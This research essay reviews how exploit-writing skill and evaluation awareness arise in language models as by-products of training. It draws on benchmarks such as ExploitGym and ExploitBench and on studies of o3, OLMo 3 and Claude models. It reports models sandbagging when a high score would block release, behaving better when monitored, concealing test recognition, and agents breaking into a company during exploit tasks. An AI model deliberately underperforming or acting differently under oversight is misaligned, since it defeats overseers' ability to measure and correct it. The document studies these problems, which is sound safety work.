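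The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed on a second simulation, of an industrial site. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts per version, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation.

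*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much larger set of 898 tasks, drawn from real vulnerabilities in ordinary applications, the Linux operating system and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model got an input that triggered the vulnerability and had two hours to build an exploit that retrieved a hidden code. A second AI system then checked that the exploit used the intended vulnerability. With the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially, but not to zero.

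Anthropic itself ran the ExploitGym trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). If exploits that used some other vulnerability also count, the totals rise to 36 for Opus 4.6 and 226 for Mythos Preview. The ratio between the models then falls from about ten to about six, which is still a large gap.

### Sixteen checks on the way to an exploit

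*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit development into 16 abilities, and a program checks each one separately, with no human or AI judge. The separate checks show how close a failing model came, which a single pass-or-fail result would not. The test used 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, with V8's defences left on. The models received the patch that fixed each vulnerability, so the test does not measure whether they can find one. Each model had three runs per vulnerability, each of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

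The abilities fall into five tiers, numbered from 5, the easiest, to 1:

- **Tier 5** (two abilities): make V8 run the faulty function and the faulty lines.
- **Tier 4** (three): make the fault show itself, for example as a crash, in the vulnerable version.
- **Tier 3** (four): gain controlled access to memory inside the sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's data.
- **Tier 2** (five): locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox.
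- **Tier 1** (two): redirect the program, and run code of the attacker's choice.

For the memory abilities, the checking program sets a challenge with a new answer each round, such as retrieving a random number from a particular place. The model's code has to succeed in three rounds. It cannot earn credit by claiming success or reusing a value from an earlier round.

This table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which each model showed at least one ability in Tiers 5 to 2. The last column gives the number on which the model ran its own code.

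| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
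| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could reach the faulty code, which mostly takes careful reading of the patch. The bottom four rarely or never went from triggering a fault to controlling memory. The next four often did, but they rarely got out of the sandbox. The eight public models combined controlled memory inside the sandbox in 54 cases and got outside it in only 2. Mythos Preview got outside in 21 of 35 cases, and in 18 of those it then ran its own code.

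The components therefore appeared in weaker models before any model had the whole ability. Cheng and colleagues found the same order among Claude models. None before Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview reliably escaped. The order also holds within a successful run, where Mythos Preview usually had its tools inside the sandbox after about 40 turns and needed 110 to 200 turns to finish.

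Some of these results changed in a second version of the test, in which Lee and Brumley's software coached the models during the run, for instance by urging a model that had stopped early to continue. Coaching raised GPT-5.5's Tier 3 count from 13 to 22 and cut Gemini's from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 vulnerabilities without coaching, 16 with it, and 21 when success in either version is counted. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one vulnerability when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. A tester who used only one set-up would have misjudged some models, but no set-up brought a public model close to Mythos Preview.

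### The case for direct training

A rival explanation is that Anthropic probably trained Mythos Preview to attack and defend software as part of its RL. An outside observer with no inside information proposed this, based on two observations.

Attacking software suits reinforcement learning (RL) very well. Writing an exploit is hard, but checking whether it worked is easy, and there is a huge supply of open-source programs to practise on. A company that already uses RL to improve programming has most of the software it would need to train models to attack. If it also tests its models for dangerous cyber skills, those tests can serve as ready-made training tasks.

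Mythos Preview's gains seemed to be largest in cybersecurity, smaller in programming and smaller still in most other fields. A bigger pretraining run tends to improve many skills moderately, while a sharp rise in one skill usually follows targeted training on it, as happened earlier with competition mathematics.

Coding still matters on this account, because RL can reward an exploit only if the model sometimes produces one, and a model that programs badly never will. Opus 4.6's two successes on Firefox are the kind of rare success that Qu found RL could build on. By Yue and colleagues' measure, which counts any success in many attempts, Opus 4.6 could already write these exploits. Coding skill supplied the starting point on both accounts, which differ on whether more general training was enough to turn two exploits into 181.

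uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, proposes a third route. When developers use RL on coding tasks with flawed scoring, a model can earn reward by finding the flaws, so it may learn to look for assumptions that it can break. The skill would then be a by-product of careless scoring more than of coding itself, much like the box-riding of the hide-and-seek agents. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training one model with leaky scoring and another with the leaks repaired.

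### Comparing the accounts on the same evidence

The model's sharp rise in cybersecurity skill is weaker evidence of direct training than it first appears, because the model also improved sharply in other areas. Bennett (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that it scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. However, Anthropic might also have trained the model specifically for mathematics, so broad gains do not prove that the training was general.

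The size of the cyber gain is also weak evidence, because a complete exploit takes many steps and gains at each step compound. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5% of ExploitGym's tasks and Opus 4.6 on 1.7%. If every exploit took ten independent and equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from 66% to 84% would account for the whole difference, though real tasks vary far more than that. This explains the ExploitBench results only in part, because the public models did well enough inside the sandbox that their near-total failure to escape it suggests a specific obstacle. Either account could explain that obstacle.

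Anthropic's own evidence for its claim is also a correlation. The programme's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's cyber abilities to its coding and reasoning skills and cites its record scores on coding tests. We would expect high scores in both fields if coding practice produced the cyber skill, but also if Anthropic had trained the model in both.

The denial by Carlini and colleagues is stronger evidence than the rival account, which is inferred from public results, because they work at Anthropic and could know what the training contained. However, their denial is qualified by the word "explicitly". A company could truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained a model to write exploits even if it had trained the model to find and repair vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* omits this qualification and states that Anthropic did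 not train the model on security-related tasks, a claim Carlini and colleagues did not make.

The distinction matters because Anthropic had already done defensive training of this kind. Anthropic says that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, it assigned a small team to improve Claude's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic reused those training tasks for Mythos Preview, both accounts would be partly right. The model would have been trained to find vulnerabilities, and its skill at exploiting them would be a by-product of defensive training and better coding.

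This middle account is plausible. It doesn't require that Anthropic made a false statement, or that a model went straight from ordinary programming to browser exploits. It would also make the by-product less surprising, because training a model to find security holes and check that they are real takes it much of the way through ExploitBench's lower tiers. But no public evidence settles whether the Sonnet 4.5 tasks carried over, so the account remains a conjecture.

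### Trying to lower cyber skill and keep coding skill

If attacking software and writing it rely on largely the same skills, developers should find it hard to reduce one ability without harming the other. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, and reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering.

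Opus 4.7's lower score on ExploitGym does not establish that the effort worked, because the model evidently stopped early on many tasks. It succeeded on 7 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, but it spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and made about a fifth as many model calls. It may have been unable to see a way forward, or inclined to give up or decline, and the totals do not show which. On the tasks they solved, the two models made almost the same number of calls, about 102.

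Other test results make a large loss of ability look unlikely. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 in Tiers 4 and 3. Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on twelve recent attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In simulation, Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the contracts. It might have done better without the effort to limit its abilities, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the method or include a comparison with an unrestricted version.

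Even a clear drop in scores would not show whether the skill was gone or only latent. O'Brien and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge of biology came back after fine-tuning on unrelated articles. Fine-tuning Opus 4.7 on a little ordinary code would be a similar test. If that restored the missing cyber skill, the effort would have changed mainly what the model tends to do.

Anthropic has since relied on controlling access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity and biology tasks. This approach lets a company sell a model's coding skill without separating it from the cyber skill, but the safety of the public version then depends on how well its safeguards work.

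### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity together. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, seven months after the company released the first model it treated as High. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

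OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that ordinary users face. OpenAI agents had been attempting ExploitGym tasks when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the older vulnerabilities in their training data, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Both scores were much lower than on the older set, probably because familiarity had helped there, although the new vulnerabilities may also be harder and 20 is a small number. Familiarity cannot explain all of Astra's success, since it also found and used two previously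 unknown vulnerabilities during the test.

These results suggest a source of skill that both accounts of Mythos Preview leave out, which is pretraining text describing how people exploited particular vulnerabilities. A model can learn from this text without any RL on attacks, and the resulting ability would be a by-product of predicting text about security more than of learning to code. Cheng and colleagues describe one case that memory does not easily explain, in which Mythos Preview built a nearly deterministic exploit for a vulnerability whose public exploits all depended on chance. Lee had discussed the same approach privately with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

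The announcement's scores also allow a rough comparison of coding and cyber skill. Claude Opus 5 outscored Sol on several coding tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (52.6% against 37.3%) and the main part of FrontierCode (53.4% against 47.5%). But it scored lower on ExploitBench (70% against 78.5%), ExploitGym (22.0% against 30.3%) and SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code (12.5% against 55.9%).

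A model that is better at coding is not always better at attacking software. Safeguards or refusals may have lowered Opus 5's cyber scores, and Anthropic may have tried to limit the skill itself, as it did with Opus 4.7. OpenAI also chose the tests. But if cyber skill simply followed from coding skill, we would not expect such large gaps in the opposite direction, so the comparison is some evidence that particular training choices matter.

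Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for authorised security work, does not fully isolate the effect of those choices. BestHub's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that the Cyber version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, while the ordinary version scored 25.95%. That would be a large effect for specialised training, but BestHub also says that the Cyber version refuses less often. Every refusal counts as a failure, so some of the gain may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Wang and colleagues' figure of 120 tasks for the ordinary GPT-5.5 corresponds to 13.4%, about half the score that BestHub gives.

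*Path to Astra* explains how OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, but not how Astra learned to attack software. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. Its perfect ExploitBench score without safeguards shows that it still had the skill.

### Evidence that would decide the question

The most useful disclosure would be a list of the kinds of task in Mythos Preview's RL training, showing what each kind rewarded and what share of the tasks involved security. The list would need to distinguish between finding, repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities, and include any tasks reused from Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic could publish it without releasing the tasks themselves. If the list contained no security tasks, that would rule out direct training. Anthropic's claim would be very hard to defend if many of the tasks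 rewarded exploits.

Even if the list contained only defensive tasks, we would not know how much they had contributed. To measure this, developers could run an ablation, an experiment that repeats the training with one ingredient left out. They would give three copies of one pretrained model the same amount of RL. The first would practise only ordinary programming, the second would also get defensive security tasks, and the third would get exploit tasks as well. All three would then try to exploit vulnerabilities disclosed after their training data ended, without refusals or safeguards interfering.

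If the first copy did nearly as well as the third, exploit skill would be a by-product of learning to code, beyond whatever the model had learned in pretraining. If only the copies trained on security tasks got out of the sandbox, ordinary coding would not be enough, and the difference between those two copies' results would show how much defensive practice helps with attack. Developers should also fine-tune the first copy on a few exploits. If it quickly caught up, coding practice would have left it with a latent ability.

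Such an experiment would be expensive with a model as large as Mythos Preview, and smaller models might never produce a complete exploit under any training. ExploitBench's tiers partly solve this problem, because models that never reach Tier 1 could still show a difference in Tier 4 or Tier 3. But the results might not hold for the last steps, since almost all the public models that did well in Tier 3 got no further.

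Anthropic may be able to answer part of the question with less work. If it has a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort to reduce cyber skill, it could publish both versions' scores on coding tests and on each tier of ExploitBench. If the effort greatly lowered the cyber scores but barely changed the coding scores, and fine-tuning did not reverse this, that would be the best evidence yet that developers can separate the two skills.

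## How models came to recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness, without implying that the model is conscious. A model with this ability might not use its other abilities as fully in tests as in real use, which would distort measurements of them. Comparing two versions of Opus 4.7 would therefore be informative only if both used their abilities as fully in the tests as they would in real use.

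A model that fooled its testers by behaving well only in tests would need to recognise when it was being tested. Otherwise it would treat tests and real use alike, and any bad behaviour could show up in tests. It could still fool testers in other ways, for instance by misbehaving too rarely for a test to catch. Recognising a test is not enough for deception, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

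Ordinary training could easily teach a model to recognise tests, because reading context helps with almost every task. A question with four lettered options usually continues with a letter, and a hurried request for help with a cover letter does not, so a model that recognises which kind of text it is reading will predict both better. In RL, the reward depends on how somebody checks the work, so a model can score higher by working out what a hidden check will look for. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) argues that training therefore reinforces the reading of such cues as a side effect of general capability. Recognising an exam question takes much less than knowing that one is in training, which sceptics of deceptive alignment assumed would barely help a model predict web text.

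When asked directly, leading models can tell tests from real use fairly well. Needham and colleagues showed this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They measured success by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If a model gives each transcript a score s for how much it looks like a test, then, leaving ties aside,

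AUROC = P(s_test > s_real)

for one randomly chosen transcript of each kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

These figures describe models' capability to recognise tests, which *EvalDetectBench* distinguishes from their propensity to consider, without being asked, whether a task is a test and to act on the answer. Most of the evidence about training concerns this propensity, because researchers usually count how often a model mentions being tested.

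### The rise during o3's training

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported some of the clearest evidence that training for other ends can teach a model to recognise tests. They examined part of the RL training of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) later explained on OpenAI's alignment blog, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that this part was aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. None of its tasks concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

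The researchers ran copies of the model saved during this training on tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty, and in another it could claim to have finished an impossible programming task. The share of samples in which the reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero, so the increase did not extend to every kind of task.

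Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. It increased on both the alignment and engineering tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming rose in the log scenario while reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

In one test, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. In a variant, it was told that a low score would block it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to score badly. Since both versions disclosed the evaluation, the increase cannot have come from better detection. The model had become more inclined to reason about the test when a high score would block its release.

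This is good evidence of a by-product, because nobody chose the tasks to produce such reasoning. It is weaker evidence that RL created the underlying ability, because the model already mentioned alignment tests in 2% of samples at the start. RL may have made an existing response more common, as Yue and colleagues think it usually does.

The rise does not seem limited to one training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from 2025, cites Anthropic's report that stated awareness of being tested also grew during the training of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 ended at about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. The rise need not continue, however. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found more metagaming late in o3's RL than early on, but no more in the newer GPT-5.5 than in the late version of o3.

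### Spoken awareness in an open model

Outsiders can study the process more closely in OLMo 3, whose developers published copies of the model from every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave these copies 444 harmful requests from five safety tests, repeating each request eight times. They then used another AI model to check the reasoning in each response for the idea that the request might be a test.

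At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning showed recognition of a test. The rate was much higher during fine-tuning, then dropped sharply after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers raised it again, by about half on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on the most realistic of the five tests.

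Much of the first rise probably came from imitation. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the fine-tuning answers, and Bharadwaj and Kirk found that 21% of a sample of them already mentioned a possible test. OLMo 3 evidently inherited the habit from those answers. It is still a by-product, because nobody seems to have selected the answers for it. The later rise during RL is closer to the o3 result, though Bharadwaj and Kirk could not examine OLMo 3's RL attempts because the developers had not released them.

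The drop after DPO is harder to explain. The preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%). As a reader pointed out under Bharadwaj and Kirk's post, training should therefore have favoured such remarks. Another reader questioned what the judge was counting, because some of the flagged reasoning only raised the possibility that a user was testing the model's limits. That is a reasonable suspicion to have about a harmful request, and much less worrying than recognising a staged scenario.

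### Reading the distinction from a model's activations

A model might also recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a probe to look for this in six openly available models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one suggested real use (e.g. "You are talking to a real user") and the other a test (e.g. "You are talking to an AI evaluator").

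A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. Let a(x) be that list at one layer for the last token of prompt x. Heidari and colleagues averaged the differences within the pairs:

v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ, real use) − a(xᵢ, test)]

The result is a direction, v, in the space of activations. For each new prompt x, the researchers measured how far its activations, a(x), lie along v. A high score means the activations resemble those for real use, and a low score means they resemble those for a test.

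They then applied the probe to 100 questions from MASK, a test of honesty, and 100 real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, drawing new samples ten times. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would correctly rank a randomly chosen test question and real request 70% of the time, clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

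The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing the answer because of the test. At least 93.9% of every model's answers got a 0. GPT-5.4 was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, so it may have missed some cases. Under looser instructions, more than half the answers from the fine-tuned OLMo models were flagged. But when they read 80 answers from four models, all rated highly only under the looser instructions, they found just four that explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

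The probe did not predict which answers would mention a test. Its scores correlated with the ratings at less than 0.19 in every model, about as weakly as scores from random directions. But pushing the activations towards the "test" side of v made such remarks more common in three of the four models tested, raising the average rating by about 0.2 to 1.5 points. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, although v came partly from sentences about evaluators, so adding it may simply have brought up the subject.

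Heidari and colleagues also applied the probe to OLMo 3 at each stage of training. The probe could already separate tests from real use after pretraining. Fine-tuning improved the separation, which then stayed about the same through DPO and RL. The direction also hardly changed after fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was at least 0.998 between the directions in the later versions. Between those directions and the pretrained model's, it was 0.72 for the smaller OLMo and 0.83 for the larger.

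This stability contrasts with the rise and fall in spoken awareness that Bharadwaj and Kirk found after fine-tuning. The two groups used different prompts, but together their results suggest that later training mainly changed how often OLMo 3 mentioned tests, not whether it registered a difference.

### A sense of being tested, or a sense of style

The main doubt about such probes is that they may detect only the style of a prompt. Test questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, while real requests are often casual or incomplete. A probe could achieve a high AUROC by detecting this difference, even if the model represents nothing about being tested.

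Heidari and colleagues guarded against this by matching the prompts in each pair for task, style and length, so the probe did not pick up ordinary differences between tests and conversations. They also tried random directions, which had an AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer. This rules out that almost any direction would separate the two sets.

Style could still explain the result, because MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. The words "AI evaluator" and the MASK questions might both activate a general representation of formal, exam-like text. One result for Nemotron, the largest of the six models, adds to the doubt. When the researchers averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt, the middle layers gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK. The direction that marked tests in two other sets of questions therefore marked real use in this one, which should not happen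 if it were a single representation of being tested.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately to test which one a probe of Llama-3.1-8B detects. She trained the probe in the common way, on standard test questions and casual requests, then had another model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests and every conversational test prompt as real use.

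A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose did much better, misclassifying 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This suggests that the model represents more than format. However, the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Devbunova's first probe had a weakness that Heidari and colleagues' matched pairs avoid, so her result doesn't refute theirs.

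In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 probes from matched prompts, one for each combination of six ways of suggesting a test and six ways of suggesting real use, keeping the tasks identical. Two probes with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but with different wordings the similarity fell to 0.37. Heidari and colleagues used one set of 16 pairs, so another set might have given a noticeably different AUROC. Noël presents this as a criticism of the probes and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

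### Whether the ability grows with model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the distance between a model's best AUROC and 0.5, which is chance level, grew with model size along a power law. They concluded that developers could forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

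The evidence for a scaling law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, saying that its anomalous patterns might come from test questions in the training data. Their measure also counts a probe as a sign of awareness when it ranks tests and real use the wrong way round. Noël shows that the trend can depend on the wording of the probe. In four Qwen models, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between score and model size, while another gave −0.82.

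Studies that don't use probes give some support to a weaker claim, that larger models use different cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details such as made-up names. In models with about 12 to 14 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or a test the model remembered. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but if the shift is real, disguising a test's format will work less well on larger models.

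### Recognition that the model does not mention

A fall in how often models say they are being tested is also hard to interpret, because they may still be recognising more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

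Donnelly and colleagues built a model that recognises tests without saying so, to check whether researchers could detect this recognition. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The researchers could then use the symbol to tell whether the model had treated each prompt as a test.

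They tried ten probes and two other kinds of method for reading activations, but none reliably predicted the symbol. One of the probes came from the same earlier work as Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs, so their result does not mean that a probe can monitor individual conversations.

The model in this experiment mostly recognised exams. When the system prompt identified it as one of the invented models, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, but to only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The methods therefore failed even though the cues were often obvious. But the model was trained to add the symbol, and its use of the symbol may not match whatever the original model represents about tests.

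Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained a model to have goals that conflicted with a company's rules and to know how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following the rules in sessions that were always monitored. The gap between its obedience when monitored and when unmonitored grew greatly, although the training did not reward it for behaving differently in the two conditions. A comparison model without the implanted goals mostly did not develop this gap. The ability to recognise oversight therefore seems to become dangerous mainly when a model also has a motive to exploit it.

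### Which sense of "latent" applies

After pretraining, evaluation awareness exists at most as latent information that a probe can find, which does not yet count as a capability. A suitable prompt might already elicit such a capability, but the OLMo experiments did not include asking the pretrained model directly.

After fine-tuning, a model can answer questions about its situation. If it identifies tests only when asked, the capability is latent in the ordinary sense. RL can then lead the model to mention tests unprompted, as in o3, and the capability is no longer latent, at least in those cases. If the model later stops mentioning tests but still recognises them, it may be using the ability regularly without testers seeing it. This is a different problem from an ability that nobody has drawn out.

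### What recognition does to test results

Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate m when it does not recognise a test and at rate m₀ when it does, and that it recognises a share r of the tests. Testers will then measure

(1 − r)m + r·m₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, it will misbehave in 4% of them overall. If a later version recognises 90%, the figure falls to 0.5%. The later version looks eight times safer, although it would misbehave just as often in real use.

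How closely real models resemble this example depends on the difference between m and m₀. Several experiments found a difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios when its stated awareness of being tested was suppressed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that removing such reasoning from o3 increased covert misbehaviour, while adding more reduced it. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on openly available reasoning models.

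The distortion is probably modest in many current tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite a study by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which open models mentioned a test in 3–6% of their answers. In those answers, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by about one percentage point. Models may also recognise tests without saying so, which could add to the distortion, and nobody can yet measure that reliably. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator considered the problem serious enough to decline to give an alignment assessment for at least one leading model.

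Further training can improve a model's behaviour in tests without making clear why it improved. In the log scenario, metagaming, or reasoning about the test, fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the RL that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied to 2.7% by o3's release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

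Test recognition undermines tests of dangerous capabilities in a more limited way. If a model writes a working exploit and a program confirms it, the exploit is real whether or not the model recognised the test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may have failed on purpose. In the test where a high score would block release, the finished o3 deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the capability training. Unlike most capability tests, that test stated the consequences openly, so the figure shows that deliberate failure is possible but not how common it is.

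## Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

Evaluation awareness looks like an exaptation. Reading context helps a model predict text, and the same skill can later help it behave differently when somebody is checking. Whether the word really fits depends on what we take as the AI counterpart of each biological term. The most natural choices are these:

| Biological term | Counterpart in a language model |
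|---|---|
| Selection | The loss or score, which determines how training changes the parameters |
| Trait | An ability, or the internal mechanism behind it |
| Function | The contribution to the loss or score that made training build the trait |
| Effect | Something else the trait can do, which played no part in building it |
| Spandrel | An ability that arose only because training built another one |
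| Co-option | The step that puts an existing ability to a new use |

The match is close for selection, at least in a simple form of RL where a model chooses from a fixed list of responses and each success adds to the weight of the response that earned it. Let pᵢ be the probability of response i, uᵢ its average reward, and ū the average reward over all the model's choices. On average, pᵢ then changes in proportion to

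pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Biologists use the same expression for the share of a population that has a given trait, with the number of offspring in place of the reward. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) use this connection to argue that training can build organised structures in a model, as selection does in organisms.

The formula doesn't allow for by-products, because each response has its own weight. In a neural network, the same parameters contribute to many responses, so an adjustment that improves one response also changes others. Pleiotropic mutations in Karve and Wagner's bacteria similarly affected several traits at once.

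The biological idea of function is harder to apply to models, because a trait's function depends on what training rewarded, not on what the developers wanted. The model's ability to keep track of what is in the chest is a by-product capability, since nobody asked for it. But training strengthened it because it lowered the loss, so in biological terms it is an adaptation, not a spandrel. Skill at attacking software is more like a spandrel if it arose from training that rewarded only repairs.

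### Prompts and further training

In biology, a trait acquires a new use through natural selection, without anyone choosing it. An animal that glides a little further with its feathers leaves more offspring, and the new use spreads. A model's abilities can acquire a new use in other ways too, most simply when a user asks for it.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare WD-40 with Play-Doh. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has apparently not changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for that purpose, adding colours and moulds. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that only Play-Doh acquired a new function.

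When someone asks a coding model to break into a website, the prompt puts the model's skill to a new use but does not change the model. Gould and Vrba also required an exaptation to help its carrier survive and reproduce. The break-in does not help the model in this way, just as writing with a quill does not help the goose, so the skill does not count as an exaptation here.

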